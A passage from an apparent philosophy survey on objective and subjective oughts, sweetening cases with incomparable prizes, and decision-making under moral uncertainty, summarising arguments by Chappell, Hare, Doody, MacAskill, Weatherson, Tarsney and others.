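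Chappell adds that full knowledge is only a rough test of the objective ought. A person who knew everything would have no reason to study, but it doesn't follow that the rest of us have none. Muñoz accepts this but thinks it irrelevant to the miners, since the aim there is to save lives, not to learn. Muñoz argues that whether you objectively ought to play a slot machine depends on whether it will pay out, not on your doubts about it. Chappell answers that the objection doesn't depend on your doubts. If one way of pulling the lever would win, but you would pull it another way and lose, it isn't true that you objectively ought to play.

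The two sides mostly agree about advice. If you asked an omniscient adviser only "Should I block a shaft?", and would block the wrong one if told "yes", then "yes" would be a terrible answer. Chappell concludes that you objectively ought not to block a shaft. Muñoz and Spencer agree that "yes" would be a terrible answer, but conclude instead that a known objective ought can be a bad guide to advice. An adviser who didn't know where the miners were could know that you objectively ought to block a shaft, but still shouldn't tell you to block one.

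Actualism has problems too. In one of Jackson's later cases, raising both your hands would be wonderful, raising neither would be fine, and raising only the left would be disastrous. You are wicked, so if you raised your left hand, you would raise only that one. Chappell says it isn't true that you ought to raise your left hand, although you ought to raise both. Critics think this refutes actualism. Chappell's view also implies obligations that you can't fulfil together. Suppose the miners are in A, but if you blocked a shaft, you would block B. Then you ought to block A, and you also ought not to block a shaft. Chappell wouldn't much mind giving up the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both.

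Even without upward monotonicity, the usual description of these cases is a problem for the Positive Link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Jill is certain she objectively ought not to prescribe drug A. If *not prescribing A* counts as something she can do, she is certain that she objectively ought to do it, even though she subjectively ought not to. Similarly, the only alternative to blocking neither shaft is to block one, so if you know that you objectively ought not to block neither, you know that you objectively ought to block a shaft.

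An actualist can reply that although blocking neither shaft is certainly not the best option, you might not be obliged to avoid it, since avoiding it could kill everyone. This is consistent, but the actualist must then give up Parfit's claim that blocking neither is certain to be objectively wrong.

The dispute seems to be largely about words, as Chappell suspects. Spencer grants that perhaps you subjectively ought to do what you know you ought to do in the actualist's sense, but doubts that the English word "ought" ever has that sense. However we use the word, knowing that *one way* of blocking a shaft is the best option doesn't justify blocking a shaft when you can't tell whether you would be doing it that way.

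### Two oughts in formal logic

Logicians have reached similar results with a puzzle by John Horty, in which someone hides a coin and you can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong one wins nothing, and refraining wins €5. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) analyses the puzzle in *stit* ("see to it that") logic, which represents what agents bring about. Its objective ought is upward monotonic, meaning that if you ought to do something, you also ought to do whatever that entails. Betting on heads is best if the coin shows heads, and betting on tails is best if it shows tails. Both bets are gambles, so the logic implies that you know you objectively ought to gamble.

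The Positive Link fails in this logic, because it doesn't follow that you subjectively ought to gamble. An act is subjectively optimal here unless another act is at least as good in every situation you can't rule out, and better in some. All three acts pass this test, since a bet on heads does better than refraining if the coin shows heads. You subjectively ought to do only what all the optimal acts have in common, so you are required neither to gamble nor to refrain. The same would be true if refraining won €9, as in the miners case. In this logic, you subjectively ought to refrain only if refraining wins the full €10.

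*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds degrees of belief and a sense of "ought" that requires whatever all the acts with the highest expected utility have in common. When the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, this correctly implies that you ought to block neither.

The semantics for "ought" can also deliver this verdict while keeping upward monotonicity. Schwarz suggests ranking possible worlds by the expected value, given a body of information, of the act you perform in them. In all the best worlds relative to your information, you block neither shaft, while in all the best worlds relative to the full facts, you block the shaft the miners are in. The subjective and objective oughts are both upward monotonic, but they use different rankings, so there is no reason to expect the objective one to guide you when you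 know only part of what it requires.

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) proposes a logic that applies obligations only to a list of available actions and selects the ones with the highest expected value. For the miners, the list is "block A", "block B" and "block neither". "Block a shaft" isn't on it, so the new puzzle doesn't arise. To add it, we would have to give it an expected value. If your chance of picking the right shaft is *q*, blocking a shaft saves 10*q* miners on average, which is more than the 9 saved by blocking neither only if *q* is above 0.9. So we would again need to know how you would choose which shaft to block.

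### Specific options and known values

We could similarly restrict the Positive Link to *fully specific* options, which leave nothing relevant open. On this version, if you know that you objectively ought to take a fully specific option, you subjectively ought to take it. You don't know this about either shaft, so the puzzle disappears. Muñoz and Spencer think the restricted principle is true. It still conflicts with evidential decision theory, as does the principle that you may choose what is certainly best.

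But it rarely applies, because you are rarely obliged to act in one specific way. You may be obliged to block shaft A, but not to whistle or to refrain from whistling while you do it. We can avoid this problem by requiring only that you know that you objectively ought to do something and that the specific way you would do it is objectively permissible.

Both versions still miss some of what made the Positive Link attractive. Suppose an avalanche has trapped 100 climbers, who are equally likely to be in cave C or cave D. You must decide which cave the rescuers will visit first and whether they will take snowmobiles.

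| Lives saved | Right cave first | Wrong cave first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With snowmobiles | 100 | 50 |
| Without snowmobiles | 90 | 40 |

You know that you objectively ought to send the snowmobiles, and you subjectively ought to send them too. The original Positive Link explains this, but the restricted principle doesn't, because "send the snowmobiles" leaves the choice of cave open. The version about permissible ways of acting doesn't explain it either, because you might send the rescuers to the wrong cave.

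Muñoz and Spencer suggest a principle about values instead of oughts, which they call the *Value Link*. You subjectively ought to do something if you know either that the specific way you would do it is better than any alternative, or that doing it is better than not doing it, whatever independent choice you combine it with. Snowmobiles save 10 more people at either cave, so you ought to send them. You don't know that blocking a shaft would save more miners than blocking neither, so the principle doesn't tell you to block one. (The second condition should require that there *is* some independent choice, such as whether to whistle, or blocking a shaft would meet it trivially.)

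The first condition judges an act by how you would actually carry it out, as actualists do, and gives no special role to what you objectively ought to do. Muñoz and Spencer accept this and conclude that the authority we attributed to the objective ought belongs instead to objective value. This fits how a decent rescuer would think. She wants the miners to live, and knowing that one of the shafts is the right one to block gives her no reason to guess. If she wanted above all to do what she objectively ought to do, she would have a motive to block a shaft, since this is her only chance of taking the best option.

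The second condition faces a difficulty familiar from Newcomb's problem. Suppose you know from your record that you pick the wrong cave 90 per cent of the time when you send snowmobiles, but only half the time when you don't, because you unconsciously want to see snowmobiles in empty caverns. Sending them then saves 55 people on average (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50), and leaving them behind saves 65 (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40). Muñoz and Spencer think you should leave them behind, although you know that sending them would save 10 more people at whichever cave you chose. They suggest applying the second condition only when your choice about the snowmobiles is no evidence about which cave you will pick.

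## Two incomparable prizes and an added dollar

If you knew where the miners were, you would know which shaft to block. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes a choice in which you couldn't find a better option even with full information, because neither is better.

The choice involves two *incomparable* prizes, P and Q, meaning that you don't prefer either to the other but aren't indifferent between them either. In Ryan Doody's version, P is a skiing holiday in the Alps and Q is a beach holiday. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to either prize would make you prefer it to the other, just as adding a penny to four quarters makes them worth more than a dollar bill. But although you prefer P and a dollar to P alone, you don't prefer P and a dollar to Q, or Q and a dollar to P.

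Bales, Cohen and Handfield give another example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. A flood threatens your mother, an avalanche threatens your father, and you can save only one of them. The government offers free grief counselling to the relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, but it doesn't help you decide whom to save.

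Orthodox decision theory rules out such attitudes. It requires *complete* preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, you either prefer one or are indifferent. A single utility function can't represent incomplete preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. Bales and colleagues think the theory should change, partly because no finite mind could hold coherent preferences over infinitely many outcomes.

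Now suppose a fair coin flip determined which prize went in the left box and which went in the right. You don't know which is where, but you see someone add a dollar to the right box.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right box | P and $1 | Q and $1 |
| Left box | Q | P |

You may certainly take the right box. Hare's question is whether you must.

### Odds and outcomes

One argument for taking the right box relies only on the odds. Each box gives you an even chance of P or Q, and the right box adds a dollar whichever you get. The right box stochastically dominates the left, once we adapt the definition to prizes that don't lie on a single scale of value. For each outcome, we compare the boxes' chances of giving you something at least as good. Both boxes have an even chance of giving you something at least as good as P, and likewise for Q. Only the right box has any chance of giving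 you something at least as good as P plus a dollar.

Hare supports this with a simpler game. A coin decides whether a single box holds P or Q, and you can take the box with a dollar or without one. You should obviously take the dollar. The two games offer the same outcomes with the same odds, so if only those matter, you must also take the right box in the first game. Hare also argues that the dollar is a reason to take the right box, while you have no reason to take the left one instead, because either box might contain P.

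The opposing argument considers each state separately. On heads, the right box holds P and a dollar and the left holds Q, and P with a dollar isn't better than Q. On tails, the right box holds Q and a dollar, which isn't better than the P in the left. So you can be certain that the right box is not objectively better than the left. A friend who shared your tastes and had looked inside both boxes would have no preference between them. It is hard to see how reason could require you to take an option that you know is no better than the alternative.

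Bales and colleagues turn this into a principle they call *Competitiveness*. You may choose an option if, in every state, its outcome is not worse than any alternative's. Taking the left box meets this condition. Refusing the dollar in the single-box game does not, because it leaves you worse off in both states. They conclude that two decisions with identical odds can differ in which options are permissible.

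### Averaging first or comparing first

To see where the arguments diverge, we can represent your preferences with a *set* of utility functions. You prefer one outcome to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher number. Suppose the set contains two functions. The first values P at 100 and Q at 80, the second reverses these numbers, and both value a dollar at 1.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
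| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right box, first function | 101 | 81 | 91 |
| Left box, first function | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| Right box, second function | 81 | 101 | 91 |
| Left box, second function | 100 | 80 | 90 |

Both functions give the right box a higher expected utility. This would be true of any function *u* in the set, because the right box's lead is

½[*u*(P and $1) − *u*(P)] + ½[*u*(Q and $1) − *u*(Q)],

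and both terms are positive. But in each state the functions disagree. On heads, the first function ranks the right box higher and the second ranks the left box higher, and on tails they swap.

In the argument from odds, we average each function's values over the states and then check whether the functions agree. We reverse that order in the argument from outcomes, and since the functions don't agree within any state, there is nothing to average.

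With a single utility function, the order wouldn't matter. If neither option were better in any state, they would be equally good in every state and have the same expected value, so an agent who maximised expected value would never have to take an option that she knew was no better than the alternative. Hare's case is the cleanest test of a concern for objective value because it needs only ordinary attitudes to risk and a fair coin. In earlier cases, that concern made a difference only if the agent had a special attitude to large or small shortfalls, or if a predictor was involved. Here, knowledge of how the options actually compare conflicts with the ranking by expected value, which is the same on every utility function. Shortfalls don't help resolve the conflict, because if the coin lands heads, the left box falls short by 21 on one function and by nothing on the other.

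### A rule for each side

Hare's preferred rule, *prospectism*, permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the set. The left box never does, so prospectism does not permit taking it.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) discusses a similar but more lenient rule for agents who have a set of probability functions instead of a set of utility functions. This *maximality rule* permits an option unless some single alternative beats it on every function. Suppose you can choose between P, Q and a city break that has a value of 85 on both functions. The city break beats Q on the first function and P on the second, so maximality permits it. Prospectism forbids it because it isn't the best option on either function. But both rules forbid the left box.

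Hare also develops a different kind of rule, called *deferentialism*, that gives the opposite verdict. It roughly lets you use a different utility function in each state. If you use the first function on heads and the second on tails, the left box is worth 100 either way and the right box 81. If you do the reverse, the right box is worth 101 and the left box 80, so you may take either box. Letting utilities vary with the state has some support from work on incomplete preferences. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves a set of expected utilities that can depend on the state in this way.

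Bales and colleagues object that prospectism is oddly sensitive to the odds. Suppose a die roll decides where the prizes go, and P has a one-in-six chance of being in the right box. Prospectism then permits you to take the left box. With the two functions above, it requires you to take the right box only if P's chance of being there is between 0.475 and 0.525. Yet in the single-box game you should take the dollar whatever the odds.

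This result seems correct, though. With the die, the left box probably holds P and the right box probably holds Q. Choosing between the boxes is therefore much like choosing between the holidays, and an added dollar doesn't settle that choice.

### What someone who cares about value should want

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, gives a deeper reason to permit the left box. Her principle, *LINK*, applies when only value is at stake. If you are certain that one of two options will bring about more value, you must choose it. If you are certain that neither will bring about more value than the other, you aren't required to choose either one.

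The first half goes further than the permission to choose what is certainly best, but the second half matters for the boxes. Schoenfield defends it by arguing that we want valuable outcomes, not "expectedly valuable" ones, so a theory of expected value shouldn't make demands that a concern for value can't explain. If everyone knows that kale and spinach are equally healthy, a doctor who insists on spinach is no longer advising you about your health. Schoenfield says that a theory that requires you to take the right box has an "expected-value fetish".

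Doody replies in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* that the whole point of decision theory can't depend on LINK, because evidential decision theory violates LINK in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory may be mistaken, but it is still a theory of how to pursue what you value.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) reply more directly in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They agree that decision theory should serve our concern for outcomes, but think Schoenfield misdescribes that concern. Suppose you can either accept a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, or take a gamble with an even chance of a job with $100,000 and 55 days or one with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. If you value salary and holiday in proportion to their amounts, you should presumably prefer the first job, which offers more of both than the gamble does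 on average. But you may be unable to rank it against either of the other jobs. You would then prefer the first job while being certain that it was no better than the one the gamble would have given you.

On this view, you care about the things that make an outcome good, such as money and free time. Caring only about whether one outcome ranks above another, all things considered, would be an "overall-ranking fetish". The same reasoning favours the right box because it has the same chances of snow and sea as the left box, and more money.

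Bales and colleagues show that we can't always count goods separately like this. Suppose you have lost your clothes in a fire, and a charity offers you one of two boxes.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right box | Voucher for suits, a suit, $1 | Voucher for casual clothes, $1 |
| Left box | Voucher for casual clothes, a suit | Voucher for suits |

Each box has an even chance of containing each voucher and of containing a suit, and the right box adds a dollar. But you want a suit and the casual voucher together far more than any other outcome, and only the left box might give you both, so you should take the left box. The example refutes the claim that you can add up reasons for each item separately. It doesn't refute the argument from odds, because the right box can't give you anything as good as that combination, so it doesn't stochastically dominate the left one. Also, in Hare's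 case, the dollar doesn't interact with either holiday.

Francis and Gustafsson point out that we can't adopt every attitude that full information would give us. Suppose one ticket gives you P and a dollar on heads and P alone on tails, and another does the reverse. You know that you will prefer one of them once you see the coin, but you should be indifferent now. Similarly, in the miners case you should block neither shaft, even though you know that full information would make you prefer to block one. Anyone who appeals to the friend who has looked inside therefore has to explain why you may copy her *lack* of preference when you may not copy some of her other attitudes.

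### Swapping the prizes

The two sides also differ on transitivity. If every function ranks X above Y and Y above Z, then every function ranks X above Z, so preferences based on unanimous expected utility cannot form a cycle.

The argument from outcomes is less successful, especially in a strong version. Besides Competitiveness, Bales and colleagues find it plausible that if some options are never worse than any alternative and others sometimes are, you must choose one that is never worse. This explains why you should take P and a dollar for certain over a gamble between P and Q. But Francis and Gustafsson show that a closely related rule for preferences, which says you must prefer one gamble to another if it is never worse and sometimes better, leads to a cycle. The cycle involves three gambles that depend on which of three equally likely states obtains.

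| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First gamble | P and $1 | Q | P |
| Second gamble | P | P and $1 | Q |
| Third gamble | Q | P | P and $1 |

The first gamble is better than the second in state 1, and they are incomparable in the other two states, so the rule requires you to prefer the first. For the same reason, it requires you to prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. All three gambles have the same outcomes with the same odds, so an agent who looks only at the odds is indifferent between them.

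The weaker claim, that you *may* refuse the right box, doesn't force you into a cycle. But an argument in Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that it also conflicts with transitivity. Suppose you have two buttons, and a fair coin has already landed. If you press the first button, you win P on heads, and if you don't, you win P on tails. If you press the second, you win Q on tails, and if you don't, you win Q on heads.

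| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press neither | Q | P |
| Press only the first | P and Q | Nothing |
| Press both | P | Q |

Compared with pressing neither button, pressing the first gives you P on heads and takes away P on tails. If having one holiday doesn't affect the value of the other, these changes balance, so you should be indifferent. Pressing the second button as well takes away Q on heads and gives you Q on tails, so you should be indifferent to that too. By transitivity, you should be indifferent between pressing both and pressing neither, and if we add a dollar to pressing both, you should prefer it. Pressing both with the added dollar gives you exactly what the right box does, and pressing neither gives you exactly what the left box does, so you should prefer the right box. You can reach this conclusion without comparing P with Q.

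Francis and Gustafsson have a similar argument that doesn't require you to be able to win both prizes. Suppose there are three equally likely states, in which you get P, Q and nothing respectively. You swap P with nothing, then Q with nothing, then P with nothing again, and P and Q have changed places. If none of the three swaps mattered to you, the overall change shouldn't matter either. The third state gives you nothing both before and after, so we can ignore it. So it shouldn't matter which prize you get on heads and which on tails.

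A defender of the left box can reply that state-by-state comparisons often fail to be transitive, as they do under the shortfall rules. But Doody (2019) argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory that lets you refuse the right box must give up transitivity, and that this exposes you to a more serious money pump than incomplete preferences do.

### Paying for the better odds

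Doody doesn't think this settles the matter in favour of prospectism, because of a further case. Suppose the right box contains an extra $20 instead of an extra $1. You can pay $2.50 to take the right box for certain, or you can roll a die for free. If the die shows 1, you get the left box, and otherwise the right one.

| | Coin heads, die 1 | Coin heads, die 2–6 | Coin tails, die 1 | Coin tails, die 2–6 |
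| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | P and $17.50 | P and $17.50 | Q and $17.50 | Q and $17.50 |
| Roll | Q | P and $20 | P | Q and $20 |

Both options give you an even chance of P or Q. Paying adds $17.50, while rolling adds about $16.67 on average, so prospectism requires you to pay. But you know that rolling won't turn out worse, and it has a five-in-six chance of turning out better. Hare defended taking the right box on the grounds that you had no reason to take the left one. Here you do have a reason to roll, because you will probably be $2.50 better off.

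A defender of prospectism can answer that paying has a hidden advantage. If the die shows 1, someone who paid has $17.50 more than someone who rolled, and the only reason this doesn't make her better off is that their prizes also differ. Weighted by its one-in-six chance, that extra $17.50 is worth about $2.92, while the probable saving of $2.50 is worth only about $2.08. The answer is consistent, but it relies on averaging across states, which the other side rejects.

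Doody proves that a permission to roll also conflicts with transitivity, given modest principles about dominance and about balancing gains against losses. Doody thinks the most promising responses are to forbid rolling or to give up transitivity.

### Trading one prize for the other

Whatever you think about the boxes, incomplete preferences can leave you worse off over a series of choices. Suppose you have P and a dollar. You may swap both for Q, since neither option is better. Later you may swap Q for P, for the same reason. You then have P again, but without the dollar.

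Peterson's *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* (2015) raises a problem of this kind for Hare's rule, and *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes a refinement that avoids it. The pump is weak because your preferences permit the losing trades but don't require them. You could avoid the pump by remembering what you have turned down and never accepting anything worse. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* also argues that someone with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, and that preference and permission are less closely linked than people usually assume. An agent with the cycle among the three gambles is in a worse position, because each trade offers her something she prefers to what she has.

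### Two strangers and many donors

In a moral version of the case, two strangers, Ann and Ben, are stranded on separate rocks, and you have time to reach only one of them. You have no idea who is on which rock. If you row to the right-hand rock, you will pass a dry blanket that would make the journey home more comfortable for whoever is there.

If Ann's survival and Ben's survival were exactly equal in value, the blanket would determine whom you should save, even if you knew who was where. Many people think something so trivial shouldn't determine who lives. Suppose instead that the two outcomes are incomparable. Then you are certain that rowing right isn't objectively better than rowing left, so LINK permits you to row left.

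But Ann and Ben each have an even chance of rescue whichever way you row. If you row right, whoever you rescue will also have a blanket, so both would want you to row right. As with the coordinator who sailed to the safer island, it is hard to say for whose sake you would do anything else. This supports the argument from odds, at least when you care about value because you care about people.

Schoenfield describes a gentler case, in which you want to give money to a meals programme or an arts programme, and neither gift would be better. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. A man is carrying a heavy suitcase east, and you could give him a lift. Schoenfield grants that many people think you should go east, but suggests that going west might be permissible and still show bad character.

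The case looks different if 10,000 donors in different towns each face this choice, and a separate fair coin decided which office is where in each town. Suppose the value of each donation doesn't depend on how many others there are. On some functions, a donation for meals is worth 20 lifts more than one for the arts, and on others it is worth 20 lifts less. If all the donors go east instead of west, 10,000 travellers get lifts. The number of donations that each programme receives will also change, but typically by only about 100, which is worth at most 2,000 lifts. The change would have to reach 500 donations for going west to be at least as good on any of these functions, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

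So the donors can be almost certain that it is objectively better if they all go east, even though each can be certain that going east herself is no better than going west. A concern for objective value therefore favours the lifts, provided that the donors think about what they do together. Even a donor who says she is responsible only for her own choice loses nothing by joining in, since going east is also no worse than going west.

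### Doubts about incomparability

All of this assumes you know the prizes are incomparable. Perhaps one is better and you can't tell which. Moon (2018), in *Value Incommensurability and Practical Reason*, argues that in most choices between apparently incomparable options, the agent can't be sure whether they really are incomparable or one is better.

This uncertainty is a reason to take the dollar. If P and Q are comparable, the right box has the higher expected value, because the coin makes each box equally likely to hold the better prize and the right box also holds the dollar. If they are incomparable, taking the right box is still permissible. Even Schoenfield thinks you have a reason to take the extra benefit unless you *know* that neither prize is better and that they aren't equal. People rarely know this about their options, so they should nearly always take an extra benefit.

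## The diner unsure whether animals matter

In most of the earlier cases, the agent knows what matters and is unsure only about the facts. A diner choosing between a steak and a vegetable curry may instead know how the cow lived and died, but not whether it is wrong to eat it. She thinks animals probably don't matter morally, in which case the steak is harmless and slightly more enjoyable. If they do matter, eating the steak is gravely wrong.

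Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*. Catholic theologians were already arguing about similar problems in the sixteenth century, but in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord counted only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that discussed the topic at length. They assess an option by its *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing it on a given moral theory. They then ask what a rational and morally conscientious person would prefer, given how likely she thinks each theory is.

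### Three rules for one meal

Suppose the diner's credence that animals matter is 0.1, and that the two meals have the following choiceworthiness.

| | Animals don't matter (credence 0.9) | Animals matter (credence 0.1) | Expected choiceworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steak | 1 | −100 | −9.1 |
| Curry | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the rule called *My Favourite Theory*, she follows the moral theory she finds most likely. She therefore acts as if animals didn't matter and orders the steak.

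Under *My Favourite Option*, she chooses whatever is most likely to be right, so her choice depends on what "right" means. MacAskill and colleagues usually count only the most choiceworthy option as right. In that sense, the steak has a 0.9 chance of being right, and she orders it. If "right" just means permissible, she orders the curry, which is certain to be right, since surely nobody is obliged to eat a steak for a little pleasure.

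MacAskill and colleagues defend *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, at least where the theories allow us to calculate it. The steak scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1 and the curry scores 0, so she orders the curry. With these stakes, she should order the steak only if her credence that animals matter is below 1 in 101.

Another diner shows how the two "favourite" rules can differ even when there is only one right option. She has credence 0.4 that animals don't matter, 0.35 that they matter because they can suffer, and 0.25 that they matter because they have a right to life. My Favourite Theory recommends the steak, although she thinks eating it is probably wrong. If we counted the two views against the steak as versions of one theory, the same rule would recommend the curry. My Favourite Option avoids this problem because it adds up her credence in all the theories on which an option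 is right.

Under both rules, the stakes make no difference to the choice. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, imagines someone who is 80 per cent confident that she has a weak obligation to keep a promise by giving to a school reunion fund. She is 20 per cent confident that she has a much stronger obligation to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly instead. Both rules favour the reunion fund. If she *hedges*, meaning that she weighs each possible obligation's strength as well as its probability, she may have to choose the charity.

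Tarsney also constructs a moral version of the drug case, in which the option most likely to be best is again a bad choice. A ruler is equally confident that only pleasure matters and that only human excellence matters. A Spartan regime would give each citizen 100 units of excellence and no pleasure. Life inside pleasure machines would give them each 100 units of pleasure and no excellence. A free society would give them each 95 units of both. The ruler is certain that the free society isn't the best option, but almost anyone in that position would choose it and think the choice well founded.

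### How grave would the wrong be?

The verdict on the steak depends on the figure of −100, and it is hard to know where that figure should come from. A moral theory may determine how the options rank and how the gaps between them compare, but any numbers with the same ranking and relative gaps represent it equally well. We can therefore divide every number for the view that animals matter by 100 without changing the view. The steak then has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the diner orders it.

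Hedden argues in *Does MITE Make Right?* that we have no principled way to put the values given by different moral theories on a common scale. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. The policy makes things better if total happiness matters, but worse if average happiness does. If we use the raw totals and averages as the values of the outcomes, someone unsure between the two views must support the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999 per cent confident that the average is what matters. We could multiply the averages by a large number, but any choice of number would be arbitrary.

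Ted Lockhart suggested treating all theories as having the same amount at stake in every choice. For the diner, the better meal would score 1 and the worse meal 0 on each view, giving the steak an expected score of 0.9 and the curry 0.1. With only two options, this rule always selects the one more likely to be best, so the diner no longer hedges. Hedden objects that the rule arbitrarily excludes the possibility that a choice matters far more on one theory than on another.

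Jacob Ross explains the comparisons through their practical consequences. Suppose the choice between a veal cutlet and a veggie wrap matters a hundred times more on Peter Singer's view of animals than on traditional morality. According to Ross, this means, among other things, that someone torn between the two views should order the wrap if and only if her credence in Singer's view is above 0.01. Hedden points out that this is circular if we wanted the comparison to work out what she should order.

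The diner's two views may still be easier to compare than those of someone choosing a population policy. Sepielli once suggested lining up theories' scales by using cases on which the theories agree. This leads to contradictions for total and average happiness. If we make the two views agree about one person with a happiness of 10, they disagree about two such people, who count as 20 on the total view and 10 on the average view. But the diner's two views may agree completely about human beings and differ only about whether animals count too. If a stranger's broken arm is equally bad on both views, and eating the steak is worse than that on one of them, we have some idea how wrong eating it would be on that view. Tarsney likewise thinks a general theory should start with uncertainty between closely related views, where the comparisons are clear.

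Hedging becomes more complicated when the agent is also unsure about the facts. Two theories might agree about how good every outcome is, while only one demands extra caution about risk. An agent who knew all the facts would then have no moral uncertainty, but the theories could still disagree about a gamble. In *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), Ittay Nissan-Rozen uses a counterexample to argue that we can't plausibly account for moral and factual uncertainty at the same time. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the argument relies on a dominance principle. They think this principle shouldn't seem plausible to anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously and is unsure how cautious she morally ought to be.

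### Caring about rightness as such

Even if we can compare the stakes, it isn't obvious why the diner should care about them. *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) compares two women who could each avoid a risk. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and wants to sweeten it from an unmarked bottle. She is almost sure the bottle contains syrup, but it might contain arsenic. Martha prefers steak to tofu, has studied the arguments, and is almost sure that eating meat is permissible. Both are in fact right. Weatherson thinks it would be seriously wrong for Carla to use the bottle, but that Martha may order the steak.

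Carla and Martha would need different motives to play safe. Carla can leave out the syrup because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and if animals don't matter, she doesn't need to. Her only reason to order the tofu would be that eating the steak might be *wrong*, so she would have to be moved by a concern for rightness as such.

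Michael Smith argued in 1994 that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children. In a passage that Weatherson quotes, Smith calls caring only about doing what is right "a fetish or moral vice, not the one and only moral virtue". His idea is related to Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his drowning wife or a stranger. If the man has to check before jumping in that morality allows him to save his wife, he has had "one thought too many".

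Weatherson compares this with a case about self-interest. Bruce can spend the evening playing video games with friends or looking at paintings. He would enjoy the games more, and he wouldn't learn anything new from the paintings. He is almost sure that only health, happiness and friendship make his life go well, but he gives some credence to the view that "higher" pleasures are worth more. Weatherson thinks Bruce can rationally ignore this possibility. It is irrational to risk the things that actually make up your welfare for no gain, but it doesn't follow that you must protect everything that *might* make it up.

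A diner who hedges must care about how much is morally at stake, not just about acting rightly. Graham's conscientious doctor cares about this when she accepts a minor wrong to avoid the risk of a grave one. Someone who wanted only to act rightly would have no reason to care how grave a wrong might be, so she would follow My Favourite Option. She would be the moral counterpart of the agent who wants the best option and doesn't care how far she falls short.

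Weatherson also argues that the simplest principle behind moral caution undermines itself. Under this principle, it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when you have an alternative that is certainly permissible. If Martha accepts this principle and knows her own mind, she can deduce that eating the steak is wrong, so she can't coherently remain almost sure that it is permissible. Defenders of hedging can avoid the contradiction by claiming that eating the steak would be *irrational*, not wrong. Weatherson finds it odd to conclude that Martha is perfectly moral but irrational for running a moral risk.

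### Ordinary conscientiousness

Tarsney argues that acting rationally means choosing in line with your beliefs about which options the objective reasons favour. Simon, for example, believes that he ought to fast in the desert, but partying in the city would better satisfy his desires. If he parties, he will have to admit to himself that he is making a mistake, whereas he can justify fasting to himself despite everything he gives up. Tarsney concludes that fasting is the rational choice. Humeans must disagree, because they think rationality is about satisfying one's desires.

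By this standard, a diner who was certain that the steak was wrong would be irrational to order it. It would be strange if a credence of 0.1 in the same claim had no influence on her, since we don't treat beliefs about facts this way. Tarsney observes that the usual arguments for taking account of factual uncertainty carry over to moral uncertainty. Jill can't reliably pick the drug that cures and the ruler can't reliably pick the best regime, so it makes sense for both to limit how far they expect to fall short.

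This gives the diner a reason to hedge even if she has no wish to. But a conscientious person would presumably have such a wish, and several replies suggest that it needn't be a fetish. An airline pilot can do safety checks out of concern for the passengers without thinking about the passengers at every step. Similarly, a conscientious person doesn't have to think about the moral law before she helps someone. And we admire a woman who returns an overpaid tax refund "because it was the right thing to do". Weatherson has to hold that people like her misdescribe their motives and are really moved by whatever makes the act right, such as its fairness.

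Tarsney reports Sepielli's reply that a diner can be cautious about meat without being concerned about rightness. She can care about the cow's suffering while being unsure whether it matters morally. She can also want to treat the cow with proper respect and be unsure whether eating it is compatible with that. Weatherson accepts motives of the second kind. For example, a diner may avoid meat because it might be cowardly to let someone else do the killing. If she thinks cows might have souls, she is unsure about a fact, and it would be immoral for her to ignore the risk.

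These replies work best for a diner who already feels something for the cow, but Jamie Dreier's account covers one who doesn't. According to Dreier, a good person also wants to come to care about whatever matters. If she decides that animal suffering matters, she tries to start caring about it, and that concern can then move her to act without any thought of rightness. Tarsney extends this to partial belief, so a diner who thinks that animals might matter has some reason to care a little more about them.

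Something like a concern for getting morality right seems necessary to explain how good people respond to moral arguments. Suppose a utilitarian becomes convinced that she must keep her promises even when breaking them would make people happier. If she cared only about happiness, her new belief would leave her motives unchanged. Weatherson sees moral reflection as an attempt to organise and reconcile the values we already have. That fits many cases, but a person whose sympathies are too narrow may be able to recognise this only through her conscience.

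Weatherson's comparison with self-interest isn't convincing either. In his companion example, Bob, who gets no pleasure from art, walks straight home instead of stopping at a gallery. Tarsney suspects that we approve of Bob's choice partly because few of us believe that looking at great paintings without enjoying them makes anyone's life better. Psychologists distinguish how pleasant people's experiences are from how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. Someone who thinks that only pleasantness matters, but isn't sure, could sensibly give up a little of it for an experience she will look back on with satisfaction.

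### Blame and moral error

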